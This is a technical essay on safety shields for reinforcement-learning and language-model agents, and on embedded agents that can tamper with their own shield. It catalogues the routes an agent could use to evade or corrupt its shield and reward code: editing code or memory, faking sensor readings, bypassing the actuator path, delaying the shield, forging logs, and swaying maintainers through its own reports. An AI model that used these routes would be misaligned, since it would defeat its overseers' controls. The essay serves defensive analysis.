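# Agents that can modify their own safety shield

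## What a safety shield is and how it is computed

A safety shield is a program that checks what a learning or planning system, called the agent, is about to do and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a stated safety rule. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically how programs behave. Their main advantage is that the proof depends only on the shield, the rule and a model of the environment, so the agent may be a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

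Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 as an attachment to reactive systems, which are controllers that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error, and much of the later work builds on that construction. Its proofs assume that the agent cannot alter the shield. A program that only opens and closes a valve meets this assumption almost automatically, but the assumption is substantial when the agent can edit files and start processes on the computer that runs its shield.

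### The agent, the environment and the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each time step, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the step was for the task. The agent uses these rewards to look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The program and data that produce the rewards are the reward code, and in a real installation they are stored on disk like any other file.

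The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a starting state, a set A of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. For each state s and action a, P(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step from s to s′. The distribution depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For a delivery drone, the states might be the cells of a grid and the actions the four compass directions. Wind would make the outcome of "fly north" uncertain.

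The usual MDP does not represent the agent's own code. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents modeled this way "dualistic", meaning that they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels, as a player interacts with a video game only through the controller. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, so events in that world can change its code and memory.

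### Rules that a shield can enforce

Shields typically enforce safety properties, which are rules of the form "something bad never happens". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property as a rule for which every infinite run that breaks it has a finite beginning, a "bad prefix", after which every continuation breaks it too. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property because a crash completes the bad prefix. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also one, because a drone that hasn't arrived by minute 31 has already broken the rule. "The drone arrives eventually" is a liveness property. However long the drone has been in the air, it might still arrive, so no finite flight is enough to establish a breach. Liveness properties are awkward for a shield because there may never be a definite moment at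 which it has to step in.

Designers often write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of these operators are enough here. The formula X p is true when p holds at the next step, and G p is true when p holds now and at every later step. So G(level < 100) means the level always stays below 100, and G(alarm → X stop) means that a stop follows every alarm one step later.

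### From the rule to the shield

The designer supplies a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the shield from them. Alshiekh and colleagues first translate the rule into a specification automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a description of the environment and the agent's action at each time step. Some of its states count as safe, and a run obeys the rule exactly when the automaton never leaves them. The automaton's states also serve as the shield's memory. For example, they count the seconds when the rule is "keep the valve closed for three seconds".

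The automaton reads only a label. A function f maps each full state of the MDP to a label, such as "tank nearly empty", from a set L and discards all other information about the state.

The model of the environment is another automaton, called the abstraction, which reads the same labels and actions. The abstraction must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more. It omits probabilities, because it only represents what is possible, and it omits anything irrelevant to the rule. A finite abstraction can therefore represent an environment with infinitely many states.

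The algorithm then combines the two automata into a safety game. Each position in the game consists of one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment player picks a label, the system player responds with an action, and both automata move accordingly. The system player wins if the play stays in safe positions forever.

A position counts as safe if the specification automaton is in a safe state or if the environment has already done something that the abstraction rules out. The second condition applies because the designer asked only for a shield that works in environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions that meet the second condition into a single "paradise state", from which the system player always wins. A shield in this state permits every action, so one event outside the model is enough to switch off the protection.

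The next step is to compute the winning region W, the set of positions from which the system player can stay safe whatever the environment player does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the calculation as a backward sweep. The sweep first marks the unsafe positions. It then marks every position from which the environment player can force the play into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no new positions to mark. W is the set of positions left unmarked. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

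The shield's rule now follows directly. At position g, after label l, the shield permits the actions

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ(g, l, a) is the position that the game reaches next. An action gets through only if it leads to a winning position.

A designer can apply this rule before the agent chooses or after. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, hands the agent the list λ(g, l); the agent picks from it, and the shield updates its own position with the action picked. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, waits for the agent to propose an action. If the action leads into W the shield passes it on, and if not it substitutes one that does. The agent may also submit a ranking, and then the shield executes the highest-ranked action that is safe. Several common learning algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shields simple to attach. A post-shield works even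 with an agent that has finished training and has no information that a shield exists. (What reward the learner should receive for an overridden action is a separate design choice, and it affects what the agent learns.)

Whichever version the designer picks, the shield generally has to stay on and intact for as long as the agent runs. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake and examined the finished policies (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In most of their experiments, policies learned under a shield were less safe than policies learned without one, even when the shield gave negative rewards for blocked actions.

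### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way nobody has told it. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second; with the valve closed, none. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the agent has no say in that. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, with one step per second, the rule is

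G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open).

The third part requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps whenever it closes. The last part likewise requires it to stay open for two more steps whenever it opens.

The product of the two automata is a game with 602 states, after merging all the error states into one state and all the paradise states into another. Most of these states are winning. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

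Both numbers come from looking three seconds ahead. If the valve opens at 94 litres, in the worst case 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out, so the level reaches 100 after three seconds and breaks the rule. If it opens at 93, the level reaches at most 99, and the valve can then close to stop the rise. If the valve closes at 3 litres, the tank may be empty after three seconds. If it closes at 4, at least 1 litre remains, and opening the valve then keeps the level from falling because at least as much flows in as out.

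A simpler monitor that blocked only actions that break the rule at the next step would fail here. If a tank is at 98 litres and its valve has been open for two seconds, closing the valve breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it open may bring the level to 100. No permissible action is left, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The mistake was opening the valve two seconds earlier, at 94 litres. The backward sweep prevents this by marking the position at 98 litres as dangerous, then the position at 96 litres with two seconds still to run, and so removing "open" from the list of permitted actions at 94 litres.

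The computation took less than a second on a desktop computer. In the tank, agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

### What the proofs establish

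The main correctness theorem is that no run the environment, the shield and the agent can jointly produce breaks the rule, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof is by induction. The run starts in W; if the starting position were outside W, no shield would exist for that rule, and the designer would have to weaken the rule. From any position in W, whatever label comes next, at least one action keeps the run in W, and the shield allows only such actions. So the run never leaves W, and the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the environment does something the abstraction excludes.

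A further theorem, minimal interference, limits how much a shield may block. For any action the shield forbids, Alshiekh and colleagues construct another MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which that action carries a positive probability of an eventual breach no matter what the agent does afterwards. The shield's information doesn't rule out this MDP, so the shield has to forbid the action. Because the result is relative to the abstraction, a minimally interfering shield with a coarse model may still forbid many actions that would have been harmless in the real environment.

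A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the MDP and the shield together form a larger MDP. This requires the shield's corrections to follow a fixed rule.

The stated assumptions are that the environment can be modelled as an MDP, that the designer has built a valid abstraction of it, and that the agent can take the shield's current state as part of its input. Of these, the abstraction matters by far the most. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Correct labels matter just as much, because a shield can keep the system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera recognises a collision.

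The list omits three conditions that are already built into the notation: the shield's position changes only through δ, its table of permitted actions never changes, and the environment executes exactly the action the shield outputs. These conditions hold by definition in the mathematics, but an implementation has to enforce them, and they can fail once the agent's actions can affect the program that runs the shield.

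### Shields in 2025 and 2026

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a breach, however improbable, and in a noisy environment that may be most actions. Much recent work uses probabilistic shields, which give up certainty to be more useful. A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability of a later breach if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as it can, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a software library that computes such shields and attaches them to standard training code. If no action meets the threshold, their pre-shield permits the least risky ones. They also report that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning research despite the theory behind it, partly because building the model takes expertise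 that most practitioners lack.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the permitted probability of a breach is strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee that limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. At zero risk, the classical shield does both. In the paper's five-state counterexample, suppose the limit is 0.5 and chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy stays within the limit if it takes the fatal action in only one room, but exceeds it if it does so in both. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other, so it must either block some safe policies or let an unsafe one through.

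Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless describe a probabilistic shield that is both sound and optimal, meaning that it allows all safe policies and no others. The two results are compatible because this shield also requires the agent to divide a "violation budget" among the possible next states at each step. In the two-room example, the agent would have to assign the whole budget to one room in advance, and the shield would then enforce that choice. The method also works when transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets. The guarantee now also depends on the shield keeping a correct record of the remaining budget.

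Two other papers reduce what the designer must know beforehand. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and recomputes the shield as the agent's experience improves the estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does not need a complete model and trains an estimator of the probability that a multi-step manoeuvre will finish safely. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends the safety rules to limits on rates of change. It reduces the problem to an ordinary safety game whose positions include a short history of past states.

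Some shields are designed to take in a new specification while the agent is running. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The shield is computed on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, a checking program detects this and pauses the agent. A repair module then weakens the assumption, weakens the rule as well if no shield would otherwise exist, and computes a new shield. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can be given new objectives while it is running. Its guarantee carries over if the system is in the combined winning region of the old and new objectives at the moment of the update.

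In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) apply shields to language-model agents. They translate a company's written procedures, such as its rules for booking travel, into temporal logic, solve the resulting game, and check each call the agent makes to a software tool. Language models do the translation, and another model turns tool outputs into labels at runtime. The final check is deterministic, but nobody has proved that the formulas match the written procedures. Such agents act by running software, and their shields are also software.

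The layout of the system has hardly changed across this work. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places the post-shield between the agent and the environment, Pranger and Könighofer's diagrams show the same layout, and MENTOR also "sits between" the two. Arrows run from the agent to the shield and from the shield to the environment. Observations come back, but no arrow leads from the environment to the shield's code or its table of permitted actions. This layout is wrong for an embedded agent, because the shield is part of the environment, along with the reward code and the agent itself. Some of the actions the shield checks are therefore actions on the shield. A shield is sound if it allows no violation of its specification in any environment that its model covers. Can a shield soundly constrain actions aimed at itself?

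## How to find the ways an agent can reach its shield

To answer that question for a particular installation, we first need to know which of the agent's actions can affect the shield. The proofs don't help with this, because they place the shield outside the environment by definition. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), for example, defines a shield as a wrapper around an environment. A state of the wrapped system is a tuple (s, h, b, ε), where s is the environment's state and the rest belongs to the shield: h is the history so far, b is the current values of some parameters, and ε is the remaining safety budget. The environment's transition function works only on s, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite ε. On a real computer, ε is a number in memory, and whether the agent can overwrite it depends on how the machine is configured.

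### What a monitor needs in order to work

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before learning agents had shields. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that follow a program, the target, and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor runs an automaton alongside the target, and each step the target is about to take produces an input symbol. The monitor allows the step if the automaton has a transition for that symbol and otherwise terminates the target. The analysis is materially the same if the monitor instead replaces the step with an acceptable one, as a post-shield does.

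For the automaton to constrain a real program, Schneider requires the following:

- Control over the target: the monitor can stop the target from producing further symbols.
- Correct and complete input: the symbols match what the target really does, and none are missing.
- Isolation: the target cannot interfere with the automaton. It is enough, for example, that the target cannot write to the monitor's variables or transitions.

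A monitor can stop a program but not time, so it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

The usual way to get complete input is complete mediation, a design principle from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). It requires a check on every access to every protected object. This is harder when there are more ways to do the same thing. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may be hidden deep inside the target.

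A shield is isolated if the agent can't write to it, even if both belong to the same world or the same program. In prototypes that Schneider built with a colleague, for example, the monitor is extra code inserted into the target's own program, with variables that only the inserted code can use.

Monitors for language-model agents depend on the same conditions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists complete mediation, protection of the verifier and the absence of alternative paths as "deployment assumptions". *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves properties of its gate's verdicts, but its claims about what happens in the world hold only if every effect goes through the gate. The gate's designers try to ensure this by configuring the system, but they do not prove it.

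### Two gaps in the shield proof

The correctness proof of Alshiekh and colleagues has two separate gaps, which I will call the bypass gap and the model gap.

The bypass gap lies in the definition of a run. The theorem covers a sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… only if there are shield positions q₀q₁… such that, at every step i,

aᵢ ∈ λ(qᵢ, f(sᵢ)) and qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, f(sᵢ), aᵢ).

The executed action is therefore permitted by definition. The theorem does not cover runs in which some process opens the valve directly, or in which someone has altered the table λ or the stored position q, so such runs are not counterexamples to it. Recent definitions keep this restriction. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield sound if every policy that complies with it satisfies the safety rule, and a policy complies if it chooses only what the shield permits.

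The model gap is the paradise state, in which the shield permits every action after an observation contradicts its abstraction. An embedded agent may be able to cause that contradiction itself. In the water tank, the level can rise by at most 2 litres per second, so a reading that jumps from 50 to 80 litres in one second would trigger the paradise state, whether the cause is a loose wire or a process that wrote to the wrong file.

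Georgescu and colleagues measured the effect of such an event in their mine-pump simulation. One of their fixed shields enforced both pumping rules and let the agent's action through whenever the rules permitted no action. Agents with this shield obeyed the rules in all training runs. In the evaluation, where high water and methane could occur together, their success rate was zero. The experimenters caused the violation here, but the shield would have behaved the same way if the agent had caused it.

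The bypass gap and the model gap need separate fixes. Complete mediation and isolation address the bypass gap, but even a perfectly guarded shield permits everything after an unmodelled event. The model gap calls for a better abstraction, which does nothing against a bypass, or a fallback such as braking or landing, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends for states outside the winning region. However, a fallback needs a trigger, and a write to the shield's own files usually changes none of the labels that could trigger it.

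### What fails when an agent goes around the check

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) identifies which assumption fails when an agent acts without permission. In this system, an agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. For example, a contract might cap spending at 2,000 euros and the Airlock might track spending in a ledger, but the agent could exceed the cap by paying a merchant directly while another operation is running.

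If the ledger stays the same, it still shows compliance but no longer describes the account, which Ciliberto and colleagues call a failure of fidelity. If the ledger records the payment and shows a breach, but the model of the running operation did not include that possibility, coverage has failed. If the model did include it, the Airlock could never have accepted the operation. If the ledger describes the account correctly and still counts as compliant, the contract's condition was too weak to express what the parties meant by safety, which is a failure of adequacy.

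These terms also apply to shields. Fidelity means that the labels are true, coverage means that the abstraction includes everything that can happen, and adequacy means that the specification rules out what the designers want it to rule out.

### Routes to the shield

Saltzer and Schroeder describe how to find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a file. One checks whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The same checks apply to a shield, with the agent in O'Hara's place. Ciliberto and colleagues count every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent: the model, the code that drives it, and anything these start.

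Nobody can prove that a search has found every route to the shield, since they would have to anticipate every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted access paths, because it doesn't exercise them. Months without an incident are therefore weak evidence that no route exists.

Logs help only if the agent cannot alter them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks safety rules against an append-only, tamper-evident record of the agent's actions. Such a record preserves its entries, but it doesn't guarantee that they are true or that every action was recorded. Comparing two records from different places is often more informative.

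**The shield's code and memory.** Write access to the shield's program, its table of permitted actions or its stored position breaks isolation. Comparing the program's checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with that of the approved version reveals changes to the program. A changed position is harder to spot because the code is still correct. One way to find it is to feed the logged labels and actions to a clean copy of the shield and look for the step where the copy and the original disagree. These changes may be accidental. For example, a coding agent freeing disk space might delete the file in which the tank's shield stores how long the valve has been open.

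An agent can reach its shield through the labels and sensors. Sensors are part of the environment that the agent's job is to change, so this route often gives the agent more opportunities than the code does. The shield assumes that its input is correct, which is called fidelity. A false reading that contradicts the abstraction, such as the jump of 30 litres, can set off an alarm. A reading that stays at 50 litres while the tank fills is consistent with the abstraction, because inflow and outflow might be equal. The shield's log then looks normal until the tank overflows, and only a second sensor would reveal the error. A probabilistic model can include a fixed chance of sensor failure, but this describes random faults, not failures that depend on what the agent does.

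Input can also be incomplete. Schneider notes that a system may save time by forwarding only the events that would change the monitor's state, and a target that corrupts this filter can subvert the monitor.

A language-model agent writes some of the text that its monitor has to label. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, points out that shields rely on conditions a program can check exactly, while many rules for these agents depend on a fallible judge. For example, a daily cap on transfers needs only a counter and a trustworthy clock, but a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients needs a classifier that recognises personal data. Its error rate on ordinary emails does not carry over to emails worded to get past it.

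The proof needs complete mediation on **the path from the shield's output to the actuators**. The bypass gap opens if the agent has another way to cause the same effect, or if the action changes after the check. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a tool call whose input changes after the Airlock has checked the proof, which breaks the guarantee even though the checker is sound. *Kairos* (2026) adds that monitors placed where an agent calls its tools receive only the actions the agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", the monitor may have no information about what the script does. The sign of this gap is an effect without a matching permission, such as a payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the shield's log.

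An agent may influence the **specification and the abstraction** without being able to edit them, because some newer shields revise their models while they run. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues, for example, bases its estimates on the agent's own experience and assumes that the environment does not change. If a drone crosses a windy passage only on calm days and the model has no variable for the weather, the estimated risk will be too low, and the shield may permit the crossing in a storm.

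Georgescu and colleagues' automatic repairs never strengthen an assumption or a rule. In the mine example, the repaired rule no longer requires the pump to run when the water is high and methane is present. An agent that could cause false methane readings could therefore avoid having to pump. In such cases, coverage or adequacy fails while the shield's log records correct operation. Evidence of the failure is more likely to be in the version history, as a series of revisions that each permit more, or in estimates based on a narrow range of conditions.

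**The shield's computing time.** In the proof, the shield answers instantly. A real shield needs processor time and memory, perhaps on the same machine as the agent, and the environment keeps changing while the shield computes. Control over the target can then fail. Ciliberto and colleagues treat a pause as part of the operation it interrupts, so the model has to cover everything that can happen before the program resumes. In the tank, a valve that opens at 93 litres may have to close three seconds later, when the level could be 99. If the agent starts a large computation and the shield answers one second late, the level could reach 101 and the tank overflows. Warning signs are timeouts and response times that grow when the agent is busy. A system that lets an action through after a timeout has a built-in bypass.

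**The people who maintain the shield.** Maintainers can change everything listed so far, and an agent that can't edit a rule may still influence the people who can. It may write the reports they read and propose code for them to accept. A change made this way passes every integrity check because somebody approved it, but the new rule may be inadequate because it no longer excludes what the designers wanted to exclude. For example, a team that receives forty alarms a day, nearly all for harmless actions, may switch the rule off. Exceptions then accumulate in the change log, and the stated reasons for them may come mostly from the agent's own reports.

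### The reward code as a second target

An agent can reach its reward code by the same six routes. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the reward as a fixed function R in the definition of the MDP, and the wrapper in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* keeps it unchanged. The correctness theorem doesn't use R, so a shield still enforces its rule when the reward is corrupt, as long as the shield's own conditions hold. But we can no longer expect learning to lead to a good policy for the intended task. The shield's log won't show this problem. A more likely sign is that the reward rises while a separate measure of task performance stays flat.

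| Route | Assumption that fails | Possible sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and memory | R is the function the designers wrote | A clean copy computes different rewards from the same data | A clean-up job overwrites the file of reward weights |
| Inputs | R receives the true state | Reward and an independent measurement diverge | The tank's energy meter reads low, but the heating bill is unchanged |
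| Path to the learner | The learner receives the number that R produced | Rewards sent and rewards received differ | A full buffer delivers the same old reward at every step |
| Definition of the reward | R expresses the intended task | Scores rise while users complain more | Ratings that the agent solicited enter the data for the next reward model |
| Computing time | Every step gets its reward on time | Missing or default values cluster in the log | A test times out and the system records a pass |
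| Maintainers | Approved changes still fit the task | Changes cite only the agent's reports | Staff drop a valid test that the agent described as faulty |

For each route, the designers can either close it or include it in the model. Closing routes can simplify the analysis. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if the agent can act only through checked requests, any state a tool can reach with the agent present is one it could also reach with none of the agent's processes active. Designers can therefore analyse each tool once, without the agent, and the result holds for every agent.

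Closing every route is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a shared record if the model covers everything this access makes possible and the rule holds in all those cases, however the agent behaves. If a breach is possible during every operation, the check rejects every request and the agent can do no work. Some routes will stay open anyway, because a useful agent has to affect things that sensors measure and people read. The model then has to represent the shield as something the agent's actions can change.

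## How to describe the agent, the shield and the reward code as parts of one world

The MDP in which shields are usually defined has no variable for the code of the agent, the shield or the reward function. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, added a variable for code in three steps. They let an agent choose its own next policy, then let the environment overrule that choice, and finally let the environment do the agent's computing as well. They wanted to measure the intelligence of agents that are part of their world. Their paper doesn't mention shields, so the analysis of shields at each step below is an extension of their framework.

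### An agent that outputs its own next policy

The first step combines two older measures. Shane Legg scored an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Stuart Russell scored a program by its performance on a particular computer with limited time and memory. Orseau and Ring's agent gets a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. If it produces no answer in time, the system outputs a default.

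At every interaction the current policy π outputs a pair (a, π′), where a is an action and π′ is the policy that will run next. The environment answers the action with an observation o. If h is the history of actions and observations so far, the value of running π from that point is

V(π, h) = Σ π(a, π′ | o⁻) Σ ρ(o | ha) [γₜ u(hao) + V(π′, hao)].

The first sum runs over all pairs (a, π′) and the second over all observations o. Here o⁻ is the latest observation, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability that o follows when the agent takes action a after history h. The utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ, which add up to 1, set how much each moment counts. The policy's value is the weighted score of the new history plus the value of continuing with the new policy, averaged over every pair the policy might output and every observation that might follow.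 The optimal agent is the initial policy with the highest value.

A post-shield sits between the pair and the environment, where it can check both the action and π′. It needs to check π′ only if the rule is about the agent's code, such as "run only policies that staff have reviewed". For a rule like the water tank's, it can ignore π′, because the correctness theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues holds for any agent, even one that keeps changing its program, and the environment's response in this equation depends on the action and not on the policy. An agent that can rewrite only its own code therefore doesn't threaten the shield's guarantee.

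The reward is just as safe at this step. The function u is part of the equation, so no action can change it.

### An agent whose code the world can rewrite

The second step puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. Orseau and Ring call the result a space-embedded agent. The policy still proposes a successor π′, but the environment returns the policy that will actually run, π⁺, together with the observation:

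V(π, h) = Σ π(a, π′ | o⁻) Σ ρ(o, π⁺ | haπ′) [γₜ u(h⁺) + V(π⁺, h⁺)],

where h⁺ is the history h extended by a, π′, o and π⁺. The important change is in the last term, where the value continues with π⁺ regardless of what the agent proposed. Someone may have upgraded the agent in the meantime, or a disk fault may have damaged it.

Once the environment can read and write the agent's memory, separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary. The agent can write its action into π′, and the environment can write its observation into π⁺. If h now lists the earlier pairs of actual and proposed policies, the equation shrinks to

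V(π, h) = Σ π(π′) Σ ρ(π⁺ | hππ′) [γₜ u(hππ′π⁺) + V(π⁺, hππ′)].

The agent proposes new contents for its memory, and the environment decides what the memory will contain.

A shield can still check the proposal before it reaches the environment, but its approval covers only the proposal. Suppose the agent submits a harmless update to its valve controller, the shield approves it, and a backup program then restores last week's version. The tank remains safe, because the theorem covers last week's version too. The serious problem is that the shield's code and stored position, together written s, are in the same memory as the agent's. The environment now returns a new s⁺ as well, so its part of the equation becomes ρ(o, π⁺, s⁺ | haπ′s). The shield proof requires s⁺ to contain the same code and the position given by δ. This holds by definition in the original construction, but here it depends on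 ρ and may be false.

A check on the return path could compare π⁺ and s⁺ with approved copies before they run. This helps only if the world cannot rewrite the approved copies or the program that compares them.

The space-embedded agent is still protected in one way, because an outside device computes its output instantly and without using the environment's resources. The nearest practical case is a shield that runs on its own processor but stores its files on a disk it shares with the agent. The agent may corrupt the files, but it cannot slow the shield down.

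### Records that the world can forge

A shield also relies on its memory. The tank's shield, for instance, has to store how long the valve has been open. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring from the same year, studies environments that can rewrite an agent's memory but not its program.

An agent can prove that its memory has been changed if the stored history contains an action that its policy would not have chosen in that situation. But this test misses many forgeries. In one construction, the environment lets the memory grow for N steps, deletes the last N/2 of them, changes the final observation that remains, and repeats the process. The agent would have taken all the remaining actions, so the memory passes the test every time, even though the number of changes grows in proportion to elapsed time.

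A trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can deceive some reward-maximising agents indefinitely, because their behaviour eventually becomes predictable and the environment can fabricate a history that fits it. An agent whose only goal is to gain knowledge stays unpredictable, so they argue that an environment can deceive it only a finite number of times. They do not give full proofs of these claims.

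Shields are usually deterministic, and their code may be available to the agent. Anyone with a copy can produce a false log that a clean copy of the shield will accept. The test suggested earlier for a changed position, replaying the log through a clean copy, will catch accidental damage and clumsy interference but not a careful forgery. To catch a careful forgery, the designers need a log that the agent cannot write to.

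As a partial remedy, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes pairing a large, vulnerable memory with a small, secure one that the environment can neither read nor change. The secure memory holds the key for message authentication codes, short tags computed from the data. Without the key, nobody can make a valid tag for altered data. A shield could then keep its position on a shared disk and protect only the key. But an old file with its old tag would still pass the check, so the shield would also need a protected counter to identify the latest file.

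### An agent that the world computes

In the third step, Orseau and Ring remove the outside computer. The environment runs the agent's code, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides. This is a space-time-embedded agent. Its proposal π′ is now just one more event that ρ produces, and they merge the two sums into one:

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [γₜ u(hπ) + V(hπ)].

Here h is the sequence of policies so far, and the sum runs over every possible next state of the part of the world labelled "agent". The value of a history is the average, over those states, of the weighted score plus the value of what follows. The programmers choose only the initial program π₁, from all programs up to a certain length. After that, the environment's dynamics determine everything, and the length limit no longer applies.

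This equation has no channel for a shield to filter. An "action" is any part of the world's activity that someone chooses to describe as an action, and "blocking" an action is also a matter of description. The shield is a pattern in the world's state, and it works if ρ leads from states that contain the pattern to states that obey the rule. The shield's designers choose the pattern's initial form, just as the programmers choose π₁. The shield also no longer has a separate processor to protect it.

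Orseau and Ring suggest picturing such an agent in a cellular automaton like Conway's Game of Life. Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one part of it is its "heart". The utility is 1 for as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest.

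The heart could instead be a shield. The simplest candidate is a block of 2 × 2 live cells, which is too simple to check anything but can stay intact or break. The block never changes if left alone, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. Twelve cells surround it. If any of them is live, at least one cell of the block has four or more live neighbours and dies at the next step. So the block survives a step intact exactly when all twelve are dead.

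That condition covers only one step. A live cell two squares away from the side of the block, with nothing else nearby, does no damage at first, but it brings two of the twelve surrounding cells to life, and these kill part of the block one step later. A designer who wants the block to last must consider everything that could ever come near it. Neither the rules of Life nor the block's design guarantees that it will last, because that also depends on the starting grid.

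The example also shows that the designers must decide what counts as the shield. Orseau and Ring point out that a pattern may drift away from its original cells, and that the symbol π for later steps refers only to the part of the world that the utility function scores. A rule that "these four cells stay live" differs from a rule that "a block exists somewhere on the grid". Similarly, a checksum on one file would fail if an administrator moved the shield to another machine, but would still pass if the system kept the file and stopped running it.

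The reward code is another such pattern. The function u still appears in the value equation, but Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not contain any representation of it. If designers train an agent on a reward computed by a program in the world, the agent receives a number from that program's cells, which can differ from u. A full description therefore includes u, which represents what the designers want, and the region of the world's state that holds the program meant to measure it.

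### Soundness depends on the class of environments

Orseau and Ring remark that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in every environment. For each agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment only has to read the agent's code and compare it with the code of the agent it penalises.

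The same construction works against shields. For any shield s that enforces a rule some agent can break, we can define an environment that compares the shield's region of memory with s at every step. If they match, the environment overwrites the region with a program that permits everything, so s fails. It leaves every other shield in place. Therefore, no shield for such a rule is sound in all environments.

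Mild versions of this environment occur in practice. An update tool may replace a particular version of a program, and a virus scanner may quarantine a file that matches its list. An agent that can write and start programs could create such a tool itself.

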